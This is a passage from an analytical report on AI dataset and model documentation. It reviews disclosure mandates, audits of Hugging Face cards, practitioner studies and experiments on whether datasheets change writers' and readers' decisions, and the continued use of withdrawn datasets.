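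The shop has to document very little about training. If it plans to use customers' chats for training, however, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires it to tell its Irish customers so when it collects the chats. This notice partly answers a datasheet's question about notification, but it goes to the customers, and nobody has to pass it on to later users of the data.

Since the assistant is not high-risk, nobody has to describe the whole system, even though a description would help trace an outdated returns deadline. If the supplier sold a version for recruitment, then from December 2027 it would need the technical file and written agreements with the companies that supply its components. That version could also fall under Colorado's law.

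The AI Office might then supervise the large model's developer, while a national authority supervises the recruitment system. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises both only if the same corporate group developed the model and the system. If the recruitment system treated older applicants unfairly because of how the router and the large model interacted, neither regulator would necessarily have all the relevant documents.

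### The case for and against mandates

The main argument for mandates is that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps, especially on safety and training data. If only one company lists its data sources, its rivals learn from it and it learns nothing in return. A law can remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the xAI case, argues that the companies building AI systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them.

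xAI's strongest objection is that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". As with voluntary disclosure, this is a better reason to protect an exact recipe than a general summary, which OpenAI and Anthropic managed to publish without giving away any individual dataset. CAIDP adds that much of what xAI wants to protect is personal data and copyrighted work that it obtained from other people.

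A summary of training data that is vague enough to protect trade secrets may also be too vague to be useful. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between the information the law requires and the information needed to achieve its aims. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book learns little from being told that the data includes copyrighted books. She needs a way to submit the book and get a yes or no. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has called for an itemised list of copyrighted works, which would help her much more but would also reveal much more of the company's dataset to its competitors.

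A regulator or independent auditor could ease this conflict by running the novelist's search confidentially, without publishing the dataset. Someone would have to pay for this, and similar or quoted passages would make some results uncertain. Access to the dataset would also help with enforcement. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can hardly verify a summary by prompting the model, because a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it.

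The objection that documentation costs too much is more serious for small companies than for large ones. A developer with a legal department can handle another form, while a start-up might have to take an engineer off testing to write it. The EU's simplified form and shorter domain lists are reasonable responses, although they also mean less information about smaller developers' systems.

The objection to the American health rule, by contrast, is about results. A lack of demonstrated clinical utility could mean that doctors ignore the information or that nobody has properly measured whether it helps them. Only the first would be a good reason to withdraw the requirement, and finding out which is true would require studying what doctors do with the information.

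## How writers fill in documentation and whether it changes their work

A law can require developers to produce a document, but they may write it without the reflection that was the first aim of datasheets and without changing how they make the data or the model. Audits of published documents show what people write, and a few studies have followed the writers.

### What people write

Hugging Face supplies a template for dataset cards, the pages that describe datasets on its site. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were public there in March 2023. Fewer than a third (7,433) had a card with any text in it, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

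The researchers used software to check whether each card had text under the template's five main headings. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A full card may attract users, or the creators of a popular dataset may improve its card because they receive many questions. Large research groups may also produce both better data and better cards. One vague sentence under each heading would be enough to pass the software's test.

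In the top 100 cards, descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70% of the text, while the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1%. Across all the cards, few included this section, but it averaged 98 words in those that did.

A third of the cards had a section on usage, although the template did not include one. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar preference in 100 popular datasets from four websites. Usage information was the most common, while creators wrote very little about how they had generated the data or would maintain it. One likely reason is that instructions bring creators more users and fewer emails, while a paragraph about bias mostly helps other people.

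Model documentation has similar gaps. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues collected 132 documents: 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub descriptions for comparison. They checked each by hand for 22 kinds of information, and 18 of these appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% mentioned unsuitable uses, 35% discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem.

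Even some of the 35% contained little information. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model. A reader cannot tell from this whether the model treats groups equally, because other data, such as postcodes, can reveal much of what was left out.

Hugging Face displays each model's description under the label "Model Card" and offers training in how to write one, but it did not check the contents. The label and training apparently made little difference, since the cards there contained about as much information as the GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 cards discussed ethics or bias.

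Safety information looked more common by 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January. All but two had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specific to safety. This does not show that cards have improved since Bhat and colleagues' audit, because the later audit covered different models and relied partly on searches for safety-related keywords. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. The supplier of the shop's assistant could not tell from such a warning whether the model fails once in 50 requests or once in 50,000.

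Among the 500 popular models in the later audit, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. The company that made the model mattered much more, with cards from Meta and Google using more of these terms than those from Alibaba's Qwen. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that popular datasets had much fuller cards, perhaps because their sample also included datasets that nobody had ever downloaded. Popularity may distinguish serious releases from abandoned ones without predicting which serious releases are well documented.

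### Information that readers miss

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* reports a survey of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build applications with them. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Incomplete or unclear documentation was among the three main risks for 31.6% of the application builders but only 18.0% of the publishers.

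Publishers and users disagreed about where to record 16 of 20 types of information. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README, a general description file, while 42.0% of users expected them in a configuration file, where they would be easier to reuse.

Publishers and users may disagree partly because they use different names for the same document. Most publishers (65.0%) put test results in the README, while 37.7% of users expected them in the model card. Hugging Face shows the README as the model card. The survey's response rates were only 7% and 5%, so its percentages may not hold for publishers and users in general.

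Readers can also miss a serious problem that the writers have reported honestly. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. Many cover several languages, so the researchers examined each language's part separately, 25 parts in total.

One of the datasets, XTREMESPEECH, contains hateful and abusive passages from several countries. By most standards its documentation is excellent. Its creators published a full data statement, and they recruited local fact-checkers as annotators because outsiders might misjudge what counts as abuse. Yet the annotators of the Kenyan passages hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.13. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

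$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators would agree on half of the passages by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed on 56.5%. A safety classifier trained on such labels would learn from many that another annotator would have reversed.

The creators reported and discussed this figure. But a developer who reads only that local experts labelled the multi-country collection could easily assume that the Kenyan labels are reliable. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories more than the annotators, who had to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech on a scale designed for comparing countries.

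Only six of the 25 parts came with an agreement figure for that language, so some of the other 19 may be worse than XTREMESPEECH. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) makes the related criticism that a datasheet standardises the description of a dataset but offers no systematic way to judge its quality. Datasheets for labelled data could partly fix this by requiring an agreement figure for each language or country, next to the description of the annotators.

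### Fuller text and changed decisions

These audits can't show whether writing a document changed anything else. A card's length is not a reliable measure of the thought behind it, because a team may think carefully for weeks and write little, or leave a long card to its communications department. To test the first aim of datasheets, researchers need to know what the writers did differently. The table gives some examples for the shop.

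| Question | Fuller text | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| How did the creators label the chats? | "One employee labelled every chat" | Have a second person label a sample and compare the results |
| Does the data represent all customers? | "Few of the customers are over 70" | Collect more chats with older customers before training |
| Which uses are unsuitable? | "Not suitable for reports of injuries" | Send reports of injuries to a person |

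The statements in the middle column are useful to the dataset's users. But if the supplier provides only those statements, users are no better off than without a datasheet.

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed each participant and sent them a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions to answer about a dataset they had recently worked with. They interviewed each participant again about two weeks later on average. Twelve participants answered the questions in writing, and the other two discussed possible answers in the second interview.

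Many of the answers were short. Participants often answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details below it. One explained that a single line per question would probably be acceptable. Five participants gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Others mentioned only restrictions from company policy or regulations. Another participant worried that listing previous uses "could stifle creativity" by making it harder to think of new ones.

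The participants mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and thought less about whether using it was a good idea. They did not connect the questions with preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. One participant objected to speculating about how a dataset might affect the people in it, because any data could be abused. This is true, but some abuses are much easier to foresee than others. For instance, the supplier could foresee that someone might use the shop's chats to identify customers who give up easily when refused a refund.

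The exercise also seemed to prompt some reflection. One participant called it "thought provoking" and began to consider how the questions applied to other datasets. Another liked the idea of colleagues thinking about the questions even if they couldn't answer them. These comments are encouraging, but they describe what participants thought during the exercise, and the study did not follow them to see whether they later changed a dataset.

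Heger and colleagues stress that their study was not designed to evaluate datasheets. The datasets already existed, so the questions could not affect how they had been collected. Creators who saw the questions before collecting any data might have taken them more seriously. The researchers also left out the guidance on when to answer each question and did not adapt the form to the teams' work. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that grow continuously, although datasheets are intended for more stable ones. However, two of the researchers had helped to write "Datasheets for Datasets", so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

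Bhat and colleagues ran a small experiment with DocML, a tool that works inside the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card next to the code and links them to the relevant parts. It also explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card.

Researchers randomly assigned 16 participants to work with or without DocML. All learned about model cards beforehand and received a notebook with an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places. In the first of two 20-minute tasks, the participants chose a model and improved its card. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card.

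Three of the eight participants with DocML wrote about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. If the tool had no effect and the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would be in the DocML group is:

$$\frac{\binom{8}{3}}{\binom{16}{3}} = \frac{56}{560} = 10\%$$

The result is therefore suggestive at best, and weaker still because a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. DocML also did not help participants find more errors. Each group had 24 chances to correct a contradiction, three per person. The DocML group corrected nine and the other group ten.

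Writers can document an ethical concern without changing the model. In the ethics sections, all three writers mentioned sensitive information that the model used, and two named race and ethnicity. A developer who notices this could test whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups, or remove the information and compare the results. Bhat and colleagues measured what participants wrote and where they directed their attention, but do not report whether anyone changed the model as a result.

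Members of the comparison group had just learned about model cards, including the section on ethics, but most of them wrote about algorithms and test results. Knowing about a recommendation is not enough for a busy person to follow it, and a prompt at the right moment may help. But twenty minutes in a laboratory is very different from months on a real project, where people might get used to dismissing the warning about an empty section.

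Dataset creators can measure and publish a problem and still release the data, as in a case outside the laboratory that Onuoha and colleagues describe. For UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset in ten African languages, the creators set a minimum score of 70 for machine translation quality. The Hausa policy documents scored 66.37, while the Swahili ones scored 93.30. The creators kept the Hausa documents in the release. They may have had good reasons, since imperfect Hausa data could be better than none.

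A better test of datasheets would begin before data collection. A company with 40 teams about to collect data could randomly choose 20 to answer the datasheet questions before they start and have the rest answer afterwards. Outside reviewers who don't know which teams answered first could then compare the datasets, checking whether people can withdraw their data, whether the creators kept the raw version, and which groups are missing. A difference in any of these would be much better evidence of reflection than a longer document.

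### Why writers leave things out

Writers have practical reasons for giving short answers. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 publications with evidence on how people use them. Those who proposed the frameworks expected documentation to inform people about risks, help teams work together, encourage ethical deliberation and improve how organisations develop AI. The obstacles were weak incentives, poor communication, limits on what employees can do about ethical problems, and a bad fit with daily work.

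One of Heger and colleagues' participants described a lack of incentive to write documentation, saying, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." In the survey of Hugging Face publishers, about 65% said that time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation, about 40% said the same of technical complexity, and only about 13% cited competition.

Competition and legal risk seem to matter much more to large AI companies than to researchers who publish models on Hugging Face, so the two groups need different remedies. A deadline extension might help a researcher, but it wouldn't persuade a large company to name its data sources. Survey respondents may also find it easier to say they were busy than to admit they had something to hide.

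A datasheet is harder to fill in when no single person knows all the answers. For the shop's chats, an engineer may know how the supplier removed customers' names, a lawyer may have written the consent notice, and a manager may know why nobody recorded phone calls. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study usually did not ask coworkers for help when they were stuck on a question. If the supplier gives the form to one engineer, it will probably get good answers about file formats and poor ones about consent.

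Employees may also lack the power to act on what they notice. Suppose the engineer realises that the shop never told customers it would use their chats for training. She can write this down, but stopping the project would mean confronting a manager who has already promised a launch date. If she expects to lose the argument, she has a reason to answer the datasheet's question vaguely or avoid it. The datasheet may then have made her reflect without changing anything else.

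The last obstacles concern daily work. Many of the data scientists interviewed regarded their code as the best record of a dataset, partly because separate documents go out of date. Code can show that a program removed every chat under ten words, but not why, or whether anyone checked which customers write short messages. DocML is meant to solve this by putting the model card next to the code. But convenient tools may still go unused, as Bhat and colleagues found when they searched GitHub for projects using the Model Card Toolkit, available since 2020, and found only one. They suspect the toolkit helps with test results, which are easy to report anyway, but offers little help with intentions and ethical concerns.

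Writers also have few good examples to copy. In workshops for *Data Cards* (2022), experienced participants could not name an excellent piece of dataset documentation but quickly came up with terrible ones. Bad experiences can strongly motivate people to document their data, though. One team in Heger and colleagues' study had started to record where its data came from because a model had been built on a dataset with no such record, which caused the team problems. A team member called the data "very useful" but also "useless" without that record. The team showed less interest in questions unrelated to this experience.

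Some problems with documentation come from how the tools are designed. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 59 publications about tools for documenting datasets, selected from nearly 1,600 search results, and found four recurring weaknesses. The designers were unclear about how documentation would produce the benefits they promised, paid too little attention to where people would use the tool, did not address who would do the work, and left integration with other systems for later. They often started from their own needs instead of the users'. Even highly automated tools left some work for individuals.

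A tool that fills in half of a datasheet automatically may leave the hardest questions unanswered, and somebody also has to check its answers. A supplier that counts only the time the tool saves may give the engineer an hour for work that takes a day.

Neither review measured how much each obstacle matters. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications that seemed informative, and another team might have grouped the problems differently. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues mostly studied how designers describe their tools, so they can identify features that might discourage use but can't prove that those features do. The reviews probably draw on some of the same publications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the findings of both reviews fit what practitioners reported in the interviews and the survey.

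### Making documentation an institution's duty

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that designers should build documentation around institutions rather than individuals. An institution such as a company, university or dataset-hosting website can set aside time, decide who answers which questions, and refuse to use a dataset until the answers are good enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a strict version of this, in which no training dataset may enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet.

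Requiring a datasheet before a project can proceed would deal with several of the obstacles. The project's manager would have to schedule time for the work, and an engineer who discovered a consent problem could point to a company rule instead of relying on her own courage. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) argues that documentation should expose the routines and power structures that shape data. Some of the problems this exposes are beyond any individual's control. An engineer can report that labellers earned very little, for example, but usually only the company can pay them more.

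Some indirect evidence suggests that a writer's organisation affects the documentation. Chae and colleagues found that the style and depth of model cards depended on the developer. In Bhat and colleagues' audit, companies' documents were the most complete for 11 of the 22 kinds of information, though companies may also have more staff and more reason to protect their reputations. GitHub developers who had chosen to write model cards had the most complete documents for another eight, so personal motivation can also produce good documents.

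The strongest objection to requiring documentation is that people may fill in the form only to comply. Someone who hasn't looked for biases can still write "no known biases". According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, many dataset authors engage only superficially with documentation about their annotators, even though guidelines exist. A company could complete all its documentation without changing its data.

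Strict rules would also burden some researchers more than others. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that standard documentation can make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers. A doctoral student who has collected recordings of an endangered language, for example, may give up on publishing them. The paper also warns that outdated documentation can cause harm because people base decisions on it. An institution that checks a datasheet only when it admits the dataset would not prevent this.

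In the Hugging Face survey, users favoured a mandatory model card template, while publishers preferred standard names and version numbers, which would help with their own work. 60% of publishers expected resistance to a mandatory bill of materials in the SPDX format. A website that imposed a long list of requirements might drive some publishers elsewhere.

An institution could also undermine the first aim of datasheets by taking over too much of the work. If a documentation department writes every datasheet, the text may improve, but the engineers who decide what to collect never see the questions. As with drafts written by models, it would be better to delegate only the routine fields and leave the rest to the people who make the dataset, who would answer them before they start collecting. A reviewer with the authority to delay the project would then ask what they had changed as a result,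 and would accept "nothing" if they could explain why.

This would take more time than a simple check for empty fields, so it makes most sense for datasets about people or for products that could do serious harm. The supplier of the shop's assistant could spare the time for a year of customer chats. Someone who publishes datasets alone in the evenings has no employer to provide a reviewer, so a website such as Hugging Face could ask them for three or four short answers on upload, and for more only if many people begin to use the dataset.

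## Whether documentation changes what its readers do

Even a carefully considered datasheet does little for anyone but its writers until a reader acts on it. The second aim of datasheets is to help dataset consumers choose suitable data and avoid misusing it. To test that aim, researchers have to track what readers do, which takes much more effort than counting completed sections.

### Five outcomes to look for

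Suppose the supplier needs data to train a new small model, and one of its engineers finds the collection of forum posts about shopping. The collection's datasheet warns that almost all the posters live in the United States. The warning could make a difference at five points.

| Outcome | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the document | The engineer reads the datasheet | A record of what she opened |
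| Noticing a problem | She realises that the posts about refunds reflect American law | What she mentions before anyone asks |
| Choosing differently | She picks a British collection instead | Her choice, compared with the choices of engineers who had no datasheet |
| Building differently | She keeps the collection but removes the posts about refunds | The finished model, compared with theirs |
| Less harm | Fewer customers get wrong advice about refunds | What happens to customers who use each model |

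The early outcomes are the easiest to measure, but they are weaker evidence of a benefit because readers can drop out at every step. If 90% of engineers opened the datasheet, 60% of those noticed the problem, half of those changed something and half of the changes worked, only 13.5% of the engineers would end up with a better assistant.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were learning to, and had 3.5 years of experience on average. Each received a description of an imaginary project in which a national chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage, recognise repeat offenders and eventually flag suspicious behaviour. They also received 171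 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data. Boyd randomly chose 11 of the 23 to get a datasheet as well.

Participants spent about 25 minutes exploring the material, thinking aloud and planning what to do next. In the interview that followed, the direct question about ethical or legal issues came last.

Boyd had skewed the photographs on purpose. About 71% appeared to show men, and 89% white people. A system trained on them might make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white, and a shop could accuse an innocent customer of theft. The datasheet stated that the pictures came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their publication. It did not mention the privacy of the chain's customers or the danger of punishing people for predicted crimes.

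Ten of the 11 participants with a datasheet opened it and read at least part of it. Three of them exclaimed at its length and went to look at something else, but all three came back when they had a question about the data. This is more encouraging than the remark from Winecoff and Bogen's participant about losing patience after 30 to 40 seconds. People may put up with a long document if they can look things up in it. However, the participants knew a researcher was watching, and they had very few other files to open.

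Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. If datasheets had no effect and the same 11 people would have spoken up anyway, the chance that seven or more of them would be in the datasheet group is:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{23}{11}}\sum_{k=7}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\binom{12}{11-k} \approx 15\%$$

The usual exact test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference may still be real, but the experiment was too small to tell. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, a study would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

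Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues "earlier and more frequently". The only evidence for "earlier" is that more of them spoke up before the interview. The dissertation does not compare when engineers first noticed a problem, because this was often hard to tell.

Silence is also weak evidence that a participant noticed nothing. Of the 12 participants who raised no issue while they worked, 11 named one in the interview, although an interviewer's question does invite people to come up with something. The twelfth had a datasheet but never opened it. Some of the 11 may have seen the problem from the start and considered it outside their task. If so, the datasheet's main effect was to show that ethical questions were relevant, and a colleague who asked about them might have achieved the same thing with less effort.

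Four of the seven participants raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. One joked through the answers on confidentiality, repeatedly asking "do I care?", but on reading that nobody had analysed the likely effects on the people pictured, commented, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A plain "No" can therefore be useful to a reader even when it reflects badly on the dataset's creators. The datasheet's existence partly reassured another participant, who assumed that somebody must already have aired the concerns. That participant still read it critically, but a busier reader might not have.

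The only evidence on whether datasheets lead readers to choose or build differently is what participants said they planned to do. Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Chance alone would put all four in that group only about 4% of the time. But participants proposed many different actions, so some striking pattern would probably appear among them by chance. Four of the six participants who wanted a person to check the system's decisions had no datasheet, and the only participant who considered stopping the project also had none.

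Participants who noticed the skew did not always have a good remedy. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people to make the data look more diverse. The one with a datasheet gave up the idea because facial features also differ, while the one without searched for ways to do it. Another participant with a datasheet suggested deleting images on which the algorithm worked badly, which could make the test results look better without helping people who resemble those in the deleted images.

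Nobody trained a model, so the experiment did not measure the last two outcomes. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias. The screen recordings showed who had a datasheet, so Boyd knew which group each comment came from when classifying it.

### Fuller model cards and more downloads

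In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) looked at whether documentation changed which models people chose on a real website, Hugging Face. They began with the 32,111 model cards on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, while only 15.4% had a section on evaluation and 17.4% had one on limitations, so most readers had no dedicated limitations section to read.

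The cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. To find out whether better cards attract users, a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The team added them to 26 models in one week of November 2022 and to 16 more the following week. For each batch, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

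Downloads might have risen anyway, because the whole site was growing quickly. The team therefore also followed 92 similar models that got no new card, and used a method called difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in these controls from the change in the models with new cards:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the average for models with new cards and $C$ is the average for the controls. The researchers first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a model with a million downloads did not outweigh one with a thousand.

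In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect of the cards is −0.2 percentage points, effectively zero. Without the controls, the 2.2% rise would have looked like an effect of the cards. In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), and the controls showed no significant change.

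Liang and colleagues suggest that small samples or the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Small samples are the more plausible explanation. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through the same holiday. It could explain the result only if new cards work less well during holidays, and then it should have weakened the effect in the second batch too. Since only the smaller second batch showed a large effect, and the larger first batch showed none, fuller cards may increase downloads, but by an unknown amount.

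Even if downloads had certainly increased, that would not show that people chose more suitable models. Suppose the supplier's engineer reads in a search model's new card that its developers tested it only on medical papers, and she decides against it. The card has served its purpose, but the model has one download fewer. Another developer might copy the card's sample code, skip the section on limitations and use the model for something it does badly, and that download would still add to the total. Some downloads involve no decision, because software can fetch the same model repeatedly and automatically.

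### Why popular models have longer cards

In a much larger study, *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found a consistent but modest connection between documentation and popularity. The most downloaded tenth had cards with a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. When the researchers trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones, card length was the most useful of 26 features.

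Longer cards could go with more downloads even if cards had no effect on downloads. Suppose famous laboratories write 450-word cards and get 10,000 downloads whatever they write, while hobbyists write 230-word cards and get 100. Cards about twice as long would then go with a hundred times as many downloads, but a hobbyist who doubled the length of a card would gain no downloads.

Some of the other differences fit this explanation. Popular models' pages more often linked to research papers and included a ready-made citation, which suggests that many of the models came from established research groups. Adding a citation to the page of a hobbyist's model probably would not make the model popular.

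Compressed models also made up 31.1% of the models with few likes, against 14.7% of the popular ones. Many compressed models are probably copies of well-known models, so their uploaders may see no reason to write a long card, and users may like the original instead.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish causes and that they did not fully account for developers' reputations. They still recommend several of the features they found in popular models, such as runnable code. The advice is sensible anyway, because a user can hardly try a model without instructions. But more documentation may not increase downloads. In the first batch of the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the team added far more than 200 words to each card, and downloads rose no faster than for the controls.

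A card's length also doesn't show what it contains. Wu and colleagues read 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but their main analysis could not distinguish these sections from installation instructions.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

An experiment can show that people choose better only if the right choice is known. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) met this condition in *When Life Gives You AI* by simulating the AI systems. Their 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer by themselves or hand the question to one of ten systems. Participants earned a small payment for every correct answer.

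Some of the systems were "lemons", the economists' term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. Good systems answered correctly 90% of the time and lemons 15%. A third of the lemons had a high published accuracy, as a real model might if its developers had tested it on data unlike its users' questions.

The researchers compared seven conditions. In three of them, participants saw only the names of the ten systems, of which three, six or nine were lemons. In another three, with the same numbers of lemons, participants also saw each system's accuracy. In the last, nine systems were lemons, and participants saw each system's accuracy and a rating of the data behind it, which together were enough to identify the one good system with certainty.

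How useful the accuracy figure is depends on how many of the ten systems are lemons. The table shows how often participants could expect a right answer if they picked a system at random, first from all ten and then from only those with high accuracy.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Picking from all ten | Picking only from those with high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
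| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right without help. With six lemons, people who use the systems should therefore do worse than they would alone if they don't see the accuracy figure, and better if they do. With nine lemons, even people who read the figures carefully should do better working alone.

Participants used the figure. With three lemons, those who saw it gave about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten rounds than those who saw only names. With six, the gain was about 0.8. With nine, it was about 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw the figure chose better systems when they handed over a question, but they did not hand over more questions than the others. This is good evidence that a single number can produce the third outcome, choosing differently.

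Full disclosure worked less well than it could have. The 30 participants in that condition avoided the lemons and did much better than people who faced nine lemons and saw only names. But they handed over just 57.7% of the questions, although they could always identify and use a system that was right 90% of the time. By answering the rest themselves, they lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not test which was responsible.

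The experiment bears on datasheets only indirectly. The accuracy figure is more like a line from a model card. The data rating is closer to a datasheet, but it was a verdict of "high" or "low" that was always correct. The supplier's engineer gets up to 50 prose answers, written by people with a stake in the dataset, and has to judge the data herself. If participants made limited use of a verdict that was always correct, she may well use a long description even less. But she is a professional with days to decide, while the participants were members of the public with little experience of the tasks.

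The lemons were also unrealistically bad. On a question with two possible answers, a system that is right 15% of the time does much worse than a coin toss. Real systems usually differ less in accuracy, so information about them would probably improve people's results less.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Withdrawing a dataset is the clearest warning its creators can give outside an experiment. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined what happened after the creators of two face and person recognition datasets withdrew them in 2019. The datasets were MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which consists of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. The researchers read a sample of about 20% of the papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives. In 2020, papers in the sample used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its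 derivatives 73 times, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 365 uses that year.

Some of these projects may have begun before the withdrawals, since research often takes a year or more to be published. The count also has no comparison group and leaves out researchers who dropped the datasets, so withdrawal may have reduced use considerably. The figures show only that it did not end use. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used the DukeMTMC data after its removal, many of them at leading conferences.

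Readers of the official pages for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC would have learned little about why they should stop using the datasets. After the withdrawals, the MS-Celeb-1M website contained only filler text and the DukeMTMC page no longer loaded. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. When the creators took down the pages, they also removed the licences, but copies of the data remained available elsewhere.

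Datasets are often withdrawn without a stated reason. This was true of three of the six prominent withdrawals discussed in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024). The paper also describes a better approach. When the creators of another dataset, Tiny Images, withdrew it, Papers with Code kept its page and added a notice that nobody should use the dataset. Anyone who looked it up there would at least see the warning.

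Warnings about particular uses have a similar record. Peng and colleagues found 21 software collections containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which its creators had released for non-commercial research. Only three included that restriction, so users of the other 18 had little chance to obey it. The researchers also found four commercial systems whose sellers advertised their scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild, despite a disclaimer from that dataset's creators.

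The effect of documentation is less clear for the image dataset LAION-5B. Its creators advised against using it in deployed systems without first carefully investigating the resulting models' behaviour and biases. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), companies made substantial use of it to train commercial models. Any company that first investigated its model thoroughly would have followed the advice, but the number of commercial models does not show how many did.

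Researchers do not always avoid datasets that lack useful documentation. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* examines two health datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from the data-sharing website Kaggle. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. They scored 0 out of 9 on a standard provenance checklist, according to QUT (2026), the university of several of the researchers. Yet 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them, ThePrint reports. The missing information was easy to notice. In Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, Gibson, a doctoral student and one of the researchers, says he noticed it when he looked for data for his own project and asked where it had come from.

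Readers can even use criticism of a dataset to justify using it. A July 2026 preprint defended its use of the stroke dataset on the grounds that more than 100 articles had already used it. That figure came from Gibson's colleague Adrian Barnett, who had counted the articles to show how far the unreliable data had spread (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026).

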